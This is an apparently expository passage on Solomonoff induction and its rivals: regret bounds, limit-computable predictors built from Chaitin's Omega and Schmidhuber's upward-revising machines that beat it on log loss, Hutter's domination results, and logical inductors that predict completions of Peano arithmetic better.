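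There are infinitely many computable strategies, so they can't all have equal weight. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, analysed a method that covers this case. It counts each strategy's wrong calls, adds a penalty for complexity, subtracts a random amount and copies the strategy with the lowest total. The penalty and the random amount both grow with the square root of the number of rounds. If a strategy's initial weight is e^-k, the method's expected regret against it after T rounds is at most (k + 2)√T. For a weight of 2^-10 and a million rounds, this is about 8,900 more wrong calls than the strategy makes, or less than 1% of the rounds. A refined version has regret of order √(kT). The bounds hold even against an opponent who knows the method and sees all its past calls, as long as the method draws new random numbers in every round.

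So randomised guessing restores a guarantee, but a weaker one than M has for log loss. Regret can grow without bound, although regret per round goes to zero. The guesser must also be incomputable to compete with every computable strategy. Otherwise, Putnam's construction would give a computable sequence on which the guesser's expected error rate is at least one half, while some computable strategy is always right.

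The guarantee also requires that payoffs are bounded and that each one depends only on the current call. Suppose instead that the player gains a dollar in every later round if their first call is correct and loses a dollar each time if it is wrong. However the player randomises, one of the two possible first bits leaves their expected total at zero or below. But whichever of the strategies "always 0" and "always 1" gets that bit right would have earned a dollar in every later round.

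Log loss allows constant regret because it is *mixable*. Roughly, this means that whenever experts disagree, there is a single prediction whose loss is bounded by the change in the experts' weights, whatever the outcome. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (2014) presents Vladimir Vovk's theorem that mixability is enough for constant regret. Under log loss, the regret against two equally weighted experts is at most one bit, however many rounds there are. Squared error is also mixable, but *Predictive Complexity and Generalized Entropy Rate of Stationary Ergodic Processes* (2012) notes that absolute error is not. Absolute error is the distance between the stated probability of a 1 and the actual bit. It equals the chance of guessing wrong for a player who guesses 1 with that probability.

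Log loss is also the most sensitive of the mixable losses. *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (2015) shows that if no effective rival can outperform a predictor by an unbounded amount on a sequence under log loss, then none can do so on that sequence under any other computable mixable loss that rewards honest probabilities.

### When the source is computable

If we assume that a computable measure μ generates the sequence, M does well even in the guessing game. Hutter compares M with an informed guesser who knows μ and always guesses the more likely bit. Let b be the natural logarithm of 1/w, where w is the weight of μ in the mixture. If the informed guesser makes E errors in expectation, M makes at most 2b + 2√(Eb) more in expectation. For a weight of 2^-10 and 1,000 expected errors, the bound is about 180 extra errors. The bound is much tighter if μ's probabilities stay away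 from 1/2. For a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9, M makes at most about 43 extra errors in expectation, however long the game lasts.

Betting with fixed stakes gives a similar result. In Hutter's example, a dealer rolls one of two dice in each round, choosing between them by a deterministic rule. One die has two black faces and four white ones, and the other has four black and two white. A player pays $3 to bet on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. Someone who knows the rule expects to make 33 cents per round. If μ takes 20 bits to describe, a player who bets on the colour with the higher probability under M has a positive expected profit after about 4,600 rounds.

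The remaining criterion, convergence, makes sense only if there are true probabilities to converge to. M's predictions converge to those of any computable μ with μ-probability 1, so a rival could improve on M only by converging on some of the sequences where M does not. Milovanov (2020) points out in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* that such sequences exist for at least some versions of M. Sterkenburg notes that, without a true measure, it is too much to ask that a mixture converge to the correct bits whenever some predictor in it does, which is one reason to compare total losses instead.

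A rival could also count as better if it had a lower expected loss under some sources and no higher loss under any other. Hutter proved that no predictor beats a mixture of measures in this way, so any improvement under one source means a higher loss under another. For example, if a predictor's expected loss is one bit higher than the mixture's under a source with weight 2^-20, and no higher under any other source, it can be at most 1/1024 of a bit lower under a source with weight 2^-10. The theorem doesn't cover M itself, since normalising M lowers its log loss.

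### Where an unbounded log-loss win is possible

A rival predictor's total loss can fall below M's by an unbounded amount only if M does not dominate the rival. For example, a predictor that gives every bit of the hostile sequence probability 1 loses nothing on that sequence, while M loses at least n bits in n steps. This predictor is not computable, so the regret bound does not apply to it.

If the source is computable, even an incomputable rival can expect to gain very little. Let ρ be the rival's measure and μ the true one. The rival's gain on M after a string x is

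log₂ (ρ(x)/M(x)) = log₂ (ρ(x)/μ(x)) + log₂ (μ(x)/M(x)).

The first term on the right is the rival's gain over the true measure μ. Its expected value is never above zero, because no predictor has a lower expected log loss than μ. The second term is M's regret against μ, which is at most K(μ) bits plus a constant on every string. So no rival has an expected gain over M of more than about K(μ) bits, whatever oracle it uses.

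A rival could still get lucky, but a large gain is unlikely. The ratio ρ(x)/μ(x) is the capital of a player who starts with one dollar and bets according to ρ at odds that are fair under μ. By an inequality of Kolmogorov's, which *Lower bounds on the redundancy in computations from random oracles* (2016) states for even odds, the probability that such a player ever has k dollars is at most 1/k. The chance that the rival ever gains K(μ) + 20 bits on M, ignoring the constant, is therefore at most 2^-20, or about one in a million. An unbounded gain has μ-probability zero, because it would have to pass every such level.

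The same reasoning limits how much M can gain. Levin's thesis, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), notes that M's gain over any true measure, computable or not, is bounded with probability 1.

A fair coin could in principle produce the hostile sequence, even though the probability is zero, and no effective test would detect anything unusual about it. If the data come from no computable source, however, some limit-computable predictors can make unbounded gains over Solomonoff induction without depending on luck.

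## Which limit-computable predictors have lower log loss, and is there a best one?

Infinitely many limit-computable predictors have lower log loss than M in the sense that each one's loss never exceeds M's by more than a fixed number of bits on any sequence, and on some sequences its advantage over M grows without limit. Such a predictor *strictly dominates* M, which means that it dominates M but M does not dominate it. None of these predictors is the best, because each is strictly dominated by other limit-computable predictors.

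### Half M and half certainty

The simplest way to beat M starts with an infinite sequence z that is limit-computable but not computable. For example, number all programs, and let bit n of z be 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it runs forever. A program can revise its guess for each bit and eventually settle on the right value, but no program can compute all the bits.

Let δ(x) be 1 if z starts with x, and 0 otherwise. This is a measure, and it corresponds to predicting every bit of z with certainty. The rival to M is an equal mixture of the two:

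R(x) = ½M(x) + ½δ(x).

R is limit-computable because both M and δ are. A program can approximate M(x) from below, and it can approximate δ(x) by comparing x with its current guesses for the first bits of z. Since x has finitely many bits, the guesses it is compared with are all correct from some point on, and so is the estimate of δ(x). The predictions R(xb)/R(x) are limit-computable too, since R(x) is never zero.

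R(x) is at least ½M(x), so R's loss is at most 1 bit more than M's on any string. R(x) is also at least ½ whenever z starts with x, so R's total loss on z is at most 1 bit.

Suppose the data have matched z so far and M's total log loss on them is 10 bits. Then M(x) is 1/1024, while δ(x) is still 1. Bayesian updating has raised the weight of δ from 1/2 to 1024/1025, so R gives the next bit of z a probability of at least 0.999. If the other bit appears instead, δ drops to zero. From then on, R makes the same predictions as M, and its total log loss stays exactly 1 bit higher than M's.

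M's loss on z, by contrast, grows without limit. Schubert (1977) proved in *Predictability and Randomness* that the probability a universal predictor gives to ever longer beginnings of a sequence stays above some positive number exactly when the sequence is computable.

To see why, suppose that M's probability for the beginnings of z fell towards 0.1 but never below it. For some m, the first m bits of z would then have a probability below 0.15. For any n larger than m, the first n bits of z would account for at least 0.1 of that probability, leaving less than 0.05 for all the other n-bit strings that start with the same m bits. A program containing those m bits could therefore find the first n bits of z. It would compute lower bounds on M for all the n-bit strings that start with those m bits until one bound passed 0.07, which can happen only for the correct string. The program would thus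 compute z, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other positive limit.

R's lead on this z is unbounded but grows very slowly. Suppose a program contains N and k, the number of the first N programs that halt. It can run those N programs until k have halted, then print the first N bits of z. If N is a million, k and N take about 20 bits each. M therefore loses only about 40 bits on the first million bits of z, plus the length of a fixed routine and a few bits to mark where each number ends. In general, R's lead is at most on the order of log N.

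### Chaitin's Ω

R gains much faster if z consists of the binary digits of Ω, a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined. Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin flips supply its program bit by bit. As a formula,

Ω = Σ 2^-|p|,

where the sum runs over all programs p that halt after reading exactly the bits of p.

The digits of Ω are limit-computable. A program can run all programs in parallel and add 2^-|p| to a running total whenever a program p halts. The total rises towards Ω, and each of its digits eventually settles. Until then, a digit can change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. For example, if the total is 0.0111 in binary and a four-bit program halts, the total becomes 0.1000 and all four digits change.

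No program can compute the digits, because the first n of them are enough to solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. To do this, we run all programs in parallel until the running total reaches the number given by those n digits. The total can then grow by less than 2^-n. A program of n bits or fewer would add at least 2^-n by halting, so none that is still running will ever halt.

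The same fact implies that the first n digits cannot be compressed by more than a constant number of bits. Anyone who has these digits can find the output of every halting program of up to n bits, then print a string that none of those programs prints. If a program much shorter than n bits could print the digits, a program of fewer than n bits could print this string, which is a contradiction.

A sequence whose beginnings resist compression in this way is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin. By a theorem of Levin's that Hutter quotes, M then assigns the first n bits a probability of at most c × 2^-n, for some constant c and every n. M's log loss on the first n digits of Ω is therefore at least n − log₂ c bits. Apart from a constant, M does no better than a predictor that gives every bit a probability of 1/2.

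If z is the digits of Ω, R's total log loss on z is at most 1 bit. After a million digits, R's loss is lower than M's by a million bits, minus a constant. No predictor can beat M by much more than this on any sequence, because the difference cannot exceed M's own loss, which is at most n bits plus a constant after n steps.

Ω and the earlier halting sequence contain the same information, but Ω is far more compact. The first n digits of Ω are enough to determine which strings of up to n bits are halting programs. The halting sequence uses one bit for each of these strings, which takes more than 2^n bits. M therefore loses about one bit per digit on Ω but only on the order of log N bits on the first N bits of the halting sequence.

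R gains without limit on only one sequence, but the second half of the mixture can be any limit-computable measure, and some choices gain without limit on uncountably many sequences. Suppose that the odd-numbered bits are the digits of Ω and a fair coin produces the even-numbered ones. An equal mixture of M and the measure that describes this source loses at most n + 1 bits on the first 2n. By a theorem of Michiel van Lambalgen, the whole sequence is Martin-Löf random with probability 1, in which case M loses 2n bits, up to a constant.

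### Machines that revise their output upwards

These mixtures still look contrived because someone has to choose z or the source in advance. Schmidhuber found a more principled way to beat M in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), by changing the machines that define it.

M does badly on Ω because a monotone machine can never erase a bit it has printed. It can keep a running total of the halting probability in memory, but it usually can't determine when a digit has settled. A machine that could revise its output would only need to print the current total and update it.

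If programs can revise their output in any way, a program might switch a bit between 0 and 1 forever, so its output never settles. Schmidhuber proved that no limit-computable method can decide, for every program, whether its output converges.

He solved this by permitting a revision only if the new output comes later in dictionary order, where 0 comes before 1 and a string comes before its own extensions. For example, a machine may replace 0111 with 1000 or with 01110, but not with 0110. The first bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Once it has settled, the same is true of the second bit, then the third, and so on, so the output of every program converges. Monotone machines satisfy this rule automatically, because they only add bits to the end of their output, which always gives a later string.

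The running total for Ω only rises, so its string of digits only moves later in dictionary order, which these machines allow. A single short program can therefore have Ω as its final output.

Suppose a universal machine of this kind receives coin flips as input, and let S(x) be the probability that its final output starts with x. Like M, S is a semimeasure, because some outputs are finite.

S is limit-computable because each of its values is either a lower semicomputable probability or the difference between two of them. A program can't approximate S(x) by adding up the contributions of inputs whose output starts with x, because an output that starts with 01 now may later change to 10. But once an output has reached 01 in dictionary order, it can never return to an earlier string. So the probability that the final output is 01 or later is lower semicomputable, as is the probability that it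 is 1 or later. Their difference is S(01), since the strings from 01 up to but not including 1 are exactly those that start with 01. Estimates of S can move in both directions, as estimates of M's predictions do.

Schmidhuber calls a semimeasure *cumulatively enumerable* if, for every string x, the total probability of x and everything later in dictionary order is lower semicomputable. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν belongs to this class because the total is a sum with one term for x and one for each 0 in x, and adding lower bounds for the terms gives a lower bound for the total. For example, the total for 01 is ν(01) + ν(1).

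The class of cumulatively enumerable semimeasures has a universal member, which Schmidhuber built by mixing all members of the class. The mixture requires a program that lists them, but no program can determine which programs describe cumulatively enumerable semimeasures. His procedure therefore treats every program as a possible source of lower bounds and accepts new bounds only if they are consistent with a semimeasure. If a program never supplies another acceptable set of bounds, the procedure keeps the last accepted set, which describes a simple member of the class. The resulting list contains exactly the cumulatively enumerable semimeasures.

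The weighted mixture of the whole list dominates each member and belongs to the class itself, since the weighted sum of the members' lower bounds gives lower bounds for the mixture. Schmidhuber proved that this mixture and S agree up to a constant factor, as the two constructions of M do.

S dominates M because M is in the class, but M does not dominate S. For example, if the program that outputs Ω is 1,000 bits long, S gives every prefix of Ω a probability of at least 2^-1000, so its total loss on Ω never exceeds 1,000 bits. M's loss on Ω grows without limit, by about one bit per digit.

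Schmidhuber's calculation for Ω gives a bound on the order of log n bits because it considers programs that output exactly the first n digits, and these must specify n to stop in the right place. For the loss of S, the output only has to start with those digits, so a single program that outputs all of Ω bounds the loss by a constant.

Schmidhuber (2003) concluded in *The New AI* that anyone who wants a limit-computable universal measure should prefer S to M, since S dominates more and is also limit-computable. M's lower semicomputability doesn't outweigh this, since both make predictions that are only limit-computable, and a program can verify upper bounds on the past loss of either. Schmidhuber's argument succeeds if the choice is only between M and S and the criterion is log loss.

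However, S has a weakness of the same kind. It does badly if we swap the 0s and 1s in Ω, because dictionary order treats the two digits differently. As the running total rises, its flipped digits move earlier in dictionary order, which Schmidhuber's machines don't allow. No other upward-revising program can converge to the flipped digits either. If one did, flipping its successive outputs would give upper bounds that converge to Ω. Together with the running total, these would make Ω computable, which it is not.

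Schmidhuber proved that if S gives an infinite sequence a positive probability in the limit, then some program on his machines outputs that sequence. None of these programs outputs the flipped Ω, so S's total loss on it is infinite. A mirror-image predictor, based on machines that revise their output only downwards, has a bounded loss on the flipped Ω and an infinite loss on Ω. Neither predictor dominates the other, and an equal mixture strictly dominates both.

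Schmidhuber constructed strings that take n bits to describe, up to a constant, on his upward-revising machines, but only on the order of log n bits on machines that can revise freely. He suggested looking for classes of machines between these two whose outputs always converge, and doubted that there was a most powerful class.

### Why no limit-computable predictor is best

Every limit-computable predictor has a weakness like this, which can be found using Putnam's construction with a halting oracle. Let ρ be any limit-computable predictor that never gives a bit probability zero. A predictor that gives some bit probability zero can have infinite loss, but mixing it equally with the fair-coin measure prevents this and adds at most 1 bit to its loss.

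By the limit lemma, a program with a halting oracle can compute each of ρ's predictions to within 0.1. Putnam's construction uses these estimates to pick the bit that looks less likely at each step. This produces an infinite sequence z in which ρ gives every bit a probability of at most 0.6.

A program with a halting oracle computes z, so the limit lemma makes z limit-computable. The mixture

ρ′(x) = ½ρ(x) + ½δ(x),

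where δ is again certain of z, is therefore limit-computable too. It loses at most 1 bit more than ρ on any string. On z, ρ loses at least 0.737 bits at every step, or 73.7 bits after 100 steps, while ρ′ loses at most 1 bit in total. So ρ′ is ahead by more than 72 bits after 100 steps, and its lead continues to grow.

So ρ′ strictly dominates ρ. Applying the construction to ρ′ gives a predictor that strictly dominates ρ′, and so on. With equal mixtures, each round may add another bit of loss relative to ρ. If the sequence added in the first round instead gets a weight of 1/4, the next gets 1/8 and so on, the predictor's loss stays less than 1 bit above ρ's on every string, however many rounds there are.

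Even infinitely many rounds don't produce a best predictor. Each round uses the same procedure, so a program with a halting oracle can approximate the final result to any precision by running enough rounds. The result is therefore also a limit-computable predictor, and the construction can improve it too.

The proof covers S, mixtures of S with its mirror image, and normalised M. Normalised M needs separate treatment because it gives strings higher probabilities than M does, so it may do better on a sequence where M has infinite loss. The proof therefore constructs a sequence specifically for normalised M.

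Hutter found the first proof that no limit-computable predictor dominates all the others, after a discussion with Schmidhuber in Munich in August 2000, and Schmidhuber published it. His proof is about probability distributions over finite strings and does not use an oracle. It divides the strings into groups, with at least 2n strings in the n-th group, and picks the least likely string in each. A second distribution gives that string n times its original probability. The string had at most 1/(2n) of its group's probability, so it now has at most half, and the second distribution's total is at most 1. But n grows without limit, so the first distribution can't dominate the second.

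When the probabilities are only limit-computable, the choice of least likely string might keep changing. For example, if two strings are equally unlikely, small changes in the guesses could switch the choice back and forth forever. Hutter avoided this by changing the second distribution only after the guesses had moved by about a factor of two. Since the guesses converge, they move that much only finitely often in each group.

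Levin avoided Putnam's original argument by moving from computable measures to lower semicomputable semimeasures. No similar change produces a best limit-computable predictor. If we gave the monotone machines a halting oracle and redefined M with them, the new semimeasure would dominate every limit-computable measure, but by the proof above it could not be limit-computable.

Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts normalised M, which is only limit-computable, should not also accept a mixture of all the limit-computable measures. Such a mixture exists because there are only countably many of these measures, but it dominates all of them, so it can't be limit-computable. An ordinary computer could not even approximate it, so it fails Leike and Hutter's requirement for an ideal. Sterkenburg notes that moving to higher levels of computability doesn't help, because the diagonal arguments also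 work with stronger oracles.

No limit-computable predictor is the best one, so M's failure to be the best is not a reason to replace it with any particular rival. A good reason would have to concern the sequences that the rival predicts better than M. If we expect to encounter the digits of Ω, we should prefer S to M, but the proof gives no reason to expect them.

### Which classes can a limit-computable predictor dominate?

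No limit-computable predictor can dominate all the others, so we can ask how large a class one can dominate. Hutter answered this for seven standard classes in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003) and published the proofs in 2005.

Four of the classes contain semimeasures and three contain measures. The classes also differ in how computable their members are. Hutter distinguishes functions that a program can compute exactly, as fractions, from those it can only approximate, to any desired precision. There is no separate class of lower semicomputable measures, because all such measures are computable. For each pair of classes, he asks whether the first contains a member that dominates every member of the second. The answer is yes for 15 of the 49 pairs and no for the rest.

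The table below combines classes that have the same answers. Each row gives the type of predictor that has to do the dominating.

| | Dominates all computable measures and semimeasures? | Dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures? | Dominates all limit-computable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable measure or semimeasure | No | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasure | Yes (M) | Yes (M) | No |
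| Limit-computable semimeasure | Yes (M) | Yes (M) | No |
| Limit-computable measure | Yes (normalised M) | Yes (normalised M) | No |

All 49 answers follow from four results. M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and so does normalised M, which is a limit-computable measure. No computable semimeasure dominates all the computable measures, and no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all the limit-computable measures. The remaining cases follow because some classes contain others. For example, no computable semimeasure dominates all the limit-computable measures, because every computable semimeasure is also limit-computable.

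M's class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, is the only one of the seven in the table with a member that dominates the whole class. It is also the largest of the seven that a limit-computable semimeasure can dominate. Hutter considers the second property more relevant to prediction. A mixture can predict well without belonging to the class it covers, but it has to be computable in at least some weak sense.

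These distinctions depend on which classes are in the table. Hutter remarks that a limit-computable semimeasure can dominate classes larger than M's, and that there is no largest such class. The half-and-half construction shows why. If a limit-computable ρ dominates every member of some class, we can build a sequence z against ρ as before and add the measure that is certain of z to the class. This measure wasn't already in the class, because ρ doesn't dominate it. The construction then gives a limit-computable ρ′ that dominates everything in the enlarged class.

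Most of these larger classes are artificial, since they consist of M's class plus arbitrary additions. Hutter gives Schmidhuber's cumulatively enumerable semimeasures as a natural example. That class contains all of M's class and, like M's class, has its own universal predictor, a member that dominates the whole class.

Some limit-computable predictors that beat M can't be ranked against each other. Let z₁ and z₂ be two different sequences that are limit-computable but not computable, and suppose each is mixed with M in equal parts. The first mixture loses at most 1 bit on z₁, while the second has infinite loss on it, because its predictions match M's once z₁ differs from z₂. The reverse holds on z₂, so neither mixture dominates the other, although both strictly dominate M. An equal mixture of the two loses at most 1 bit more than whichever of them does better.

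## How does a logical inductor predict arithmetic better than Solomonoff induction?

A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. Its probabilities converge, and their limit provides a limit-computable predictor that strictly dominates M. Unlike the mixtures described above, a logical inductor can beat M without anyone adding a hard sequence or source to it. It predicts better than M when the data list which sentences of arithmetic are true.

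Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced logical inductors in *Logical Induction* to deal with uncertainty that comes from a lack of computing time. Someone may know how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π without having done so. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require anyone who accepts the axioms to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners can't meet this standard, and Garrabrant and colleagues wanted one that a program could meet.

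### A market in mathematical statements

Each day, the program sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 1/2. A theorem prover outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.

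A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at each day's prices that runs in time polynomial in n on day n. The value of its holdings depends on which sentences are true, so we consider their value under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values have no upper limit but never fall below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

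If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one share every day. Once the theorem prover publishes the sentence, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains another 50 cents each day. Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. If the theorem prover then shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence ever gets its own proof.

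Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their program combines all the efficient traders into one trader, giving each a budget and a weight, much as M combines semimeasures. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^-n dollars, whichever sentences are true, so the combined trader never gains more than $1 in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

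The search succeeds because traders' orders have to vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, some sentences would have no stable price. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at any other price, when it is false.

### Why the prices converge to a probability distribution

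Suppose a sentence's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 40 cents and sell it when the price next rose above 60 cents. It would earn at least 20 cents each time and never own more than one share, so it would exploit the market. The same strategy works for any other pair of prices, so every price in a logical inductor converges.

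Similar traders force the limits to obey the laws of probability. If a theorem's price converged to 90 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the theorem's publication and gain 10 cents on each. Or suppose two sentences can't both be true and their prices converge to 30 and 40 cents, but the price of "one or the other is true" converges to 80 cents. Each day, a trader could sell the combined sentence for 80 cents and buy the other two for a total of 70. The payoffs would cancel, leaving a profit of 10 cents a day.

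The limits therefore form a probability distribution over the *completions* of the axioms. A completion is a consistent theory that contains the axioms and settles every sentence, including those the axioms neither prove nor refute. The limits are also limit-computable, because a program computes the daily prices, which converge to them.

We turn this distribution into a sequence predictor by adding new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language. Each bᵢ is a statement that the axioms don't constrain, and we read it as "bit i is a 1". Let L(x) be the limiting price of the sentence "the bits start with x". For example, L(011) is the limiting price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so L(x0) and L(x1) add up to L(x), which makes L a measure.

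L(x) is never zero. If the price of a sentence that the axioms don't refute fell to zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total, but the value of its shares would grow without bound if the sentence were true. The predictions L(xb)/L(x) are therefore well defined, and they are also limit-computable.

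### Why the limit dominates M

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that L dominates M by showing how traders could profit if it did not.

Consider a trader that buys shares in "the bits start with x" whenever the price is at most 1/20 of a known lower bound on M(x), and that spends no more than $1 in total. If the price is 1/20,000 and the lower bound is 1/1,000, $1 buys 20,000 shares. If M generated the bits, these shares would pay at least $20 on average. Whichever strings the trader buys, its average payout would be at least 20 times what it spends.

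If L did not dominate M, the limiting price of some string would be far enough below M's probability for the trader to keep buying until it had spent at least 50 cents. Its shares would then pay at least $10 on average under M, so they must pay at least $10 on some sequence. The axioms don't constrain the bits, so the theorem prover never rules this sequence out. The trader would have risked at most $1 for a possible gain of at least $9.

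This trader alone does not exploit the market, because its possible gain is limited. But if L did not dominate M, a similar trader would exist for every k, risking at most $1 for a possible gain of at least k dollars. We can then combine half of a trader with a possible gain of $2, a quarter of one with $8, an eighth of one with $24 and so on. The scaled possible gains are $1, $2, $3 and so on, while the risks add up to at most $1. The combined trader would exploit the market, which is impossible, so L dominates M. Because the proof is by contradiction, it does not give the size of the constant.

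The trader needs only lower bounds on M, since a lower bound can show that a price is too low. The argument doesn't extend to every limit-computable predictor, because an estimate that later falls could lead the trader to overpay. Every limit-computable predictor, including L, is strictly dominated by some other limit-computable predictors.

### Completions of Peano arithmetic

To show that M does not dominate L, we need data on which L does better than M by an unlimited amount. Completions of Peano arithmetic are such data. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) describes the usual way to write a completion as an infinite sequence of bits, which is to number all the sentences of arithmetic and let bit n be 1 if the n-th sentence belongs to the completion. One completion consists of all the true sentences, and there are infinitely many others. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem,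 no program can print any completion.

L nevertheless gives the set of all completions a positive probability. A program can list rules that force the bits to describe a completion. The bit for each axiom must be 1, a sentence and its negation must have opposite bits, and a sentence that follows from others with bit 1 must also have bit 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, some sequence obeys all these rules.

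For some ε above 0, L gives the statement that the first n rules all hold a probability of at least ε, for every n. Otherwise, the limit of this statement's price would approach zero as n grew, and for every k a trader could buy k + 1 shares in such statements for at most $1 in total. If all the rules hold, these shares are worth k + 1 dollars, so the trader gains at least k dollars. As before, a combination of these traders would exploit the market. The set of completions therefore has a probability of at least ε. No single completion needs to have positive probability, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being any particular number.

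M gives this set probability zero. If it gave the set a probability of 0.1, a universal machine fed coin flips would print a completion 10% of the time. Gödel's theorem does not immediately rule this out, because random input lets a machine print sequences that no program can print without it. For example, a machine that copies its coin flips prints an incomputable sequence with probability 1, as Bienvenu and Porter (2014) point out in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*.

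But if a machine printed completions 10% of the time, we could use a majority vote to solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch the proof for a closely related set of sequences. The proof for completions goes as follows.

1. For some m, the strings of m bits that begin a completion have a total probability below 0.12 under M. We write a program that contains a list of these strings.
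2. To choose a value for bit n, the program computes lower bounds on M for longer strings that extend those on the list. When it has found a total probability of at least 0.08, it picks the value of bit n that has more of this probability.
3. Suppose that every completion has a 1 at position n but the program picks 0. Strings with a total probability of at least 0.04 then have the wrong bit. This leaves less than 0.08 for the completions, which is impossible because they have 0.1. So the program is right about every bit on which all completions agree.
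4. If a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove what it outputs by tracing the computation, so all completions agree about the output. Our voting program can therefore take any program p and vote on the sentence "p outputs 1". It always answers, and it is right whenever p halts.
5. Now write a program that runs this vote on its own code, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". This program halts, and the vote about it is wrong, which is a contradiction.

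The same argument works for any other positive probability. So as n grows, M's total probability for the n-bit beginnings of completions approaches zero, while L's total stays at or above ε. Once M's total is below ε/1024, at least one of these beginnings must be more than 1,024 times as likely under L as under M, so L's loss on it is more than 10 bits lower. We can make this ratio as large as we like by increasing n, so M does not dominate L.

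Bienvenu and Porter proved a stronger result. In the notation of *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024), for some computable function h that grows without limit, M's total is below 1/h(n) for every n.

L's lead is also unbounded on individual sequences. Suppose M's total has fallen to one in a million. Each beginning on which L leads by less than 10 bits is less than 1,024 times as likely under L as under M, so together these beginnings have a probability of at most about 0.001 under L. This bound goes to zero as M's total does. So if L generates the bits and they form a completion, L's lead passes 10 bits, or any other number of bits, with probability 1.

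The forum post *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* uses completions in the same way for a different predictor, which draws random programs that assert logical sentences. Its author compared the probabilities of sets of sequences and doubted that the result would hold for the usual definition of domination, which concerns strings. A reply proved that the two definitions are equivalent for measures. The comparison of totals above works directly with strings, so it also covers M, which is only a semimeasure.

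### Conditioning on axioms

The positive probability of completions matters to someone using a sequence predictor to reason about mathematics. A natural way to use M would be to let bit n stand for the truth of the n-th sentence and condition M on more axioms of arithmetic and logic each day. The probability of a sentence would then be M's probability for the axioms and the sentence together, divided by its probability for the axioms alone.

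Garrabrant and colleagues warn that these conditional probabilities may not converge, because both the numerator and the denominator can approach zero as the list of axioms grows. With L, the denominator stays above a fixed positive number. For example, if the probability of the axioms converges to 0.01 and that of the axioms together with the sentence converges to 0.004, the conditional probability converges to 0.4.

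We can also start with a logical inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic and condition its daily prices on more of them each day. The result is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. An earlier, different method was modelled on Solomonoff induction. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) gives an example in which that method's probabilities for the outputs of a simple program do not converge to the correct values.

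### The guarantee covers only the limit

L's advantage over M comes from the limiting prices, and the prices on any particular day can be bad. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days. For example, someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and all the theorems about the limit would still hold.

A program also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose it could find, for any theorem and any precision, a day after which the theorem's price stays that close to $1. We could then apply the same calculation to any sentence and search simultaneously for a proof and for a price that is too low after the calculated day. One search must succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem converges to less than $1. This would tell us whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

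The result also shows no advantage for L on data from a computable source, where any predictor's expected gain over M is limited. L may do worse than M on such data, by up to a constant.

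## On which individual sequences do Solomonoff's predictions fail to converge?

If a fair coin produces the data, M's predictions converge to 1/2 with probability 1. This allows exceptions, since every individual infinite sequence of coin flips has probability zero. For every version of M, there is a sequence that passes all effective tests for fair coin flips, yet M's predictions on it do not converge to 1/2. Some limit-computable predictors converge to 1/2 on every sequence that passes these tests, so they outperform M on convergence, but not on log loss.

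### Probability 1 and every random sequence

Some exceptions are harmless. A fair coin could in principle produce an endless run of zeros, and on that sequence M's probability for another 0 converges to 1 instead of the coin's 1/2. But nobody who saw the sequence would believe the coin was fair. The natural conjecture is that M's predictions converge to those of the true measure μ on every sequence that looks typical of μ, meaning every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for μ. Other laws that hold with probability 1 also hold on every Martin-Löf random sequence. For example, the proportion of ones in fair coin flips converges to 1/2 with probability 1, and it does so on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin.

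Levin's definition of randomness made the conjecture more plausible. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ exactly when the ratio M(x)/μ(x) is bounded above over all its prefixes x. The ratio also stays above a positive constant, because M dominates μ. So M and μ agree on the probability of every prefix up to a constant factor. This doesn't guarantee that their predictions converge, because the ratio can fluctuate forever between the two bounds. If it rises from 1/2 to 1 in a single step infinitely often, then at each such step M gives the next bit twice its true probability.

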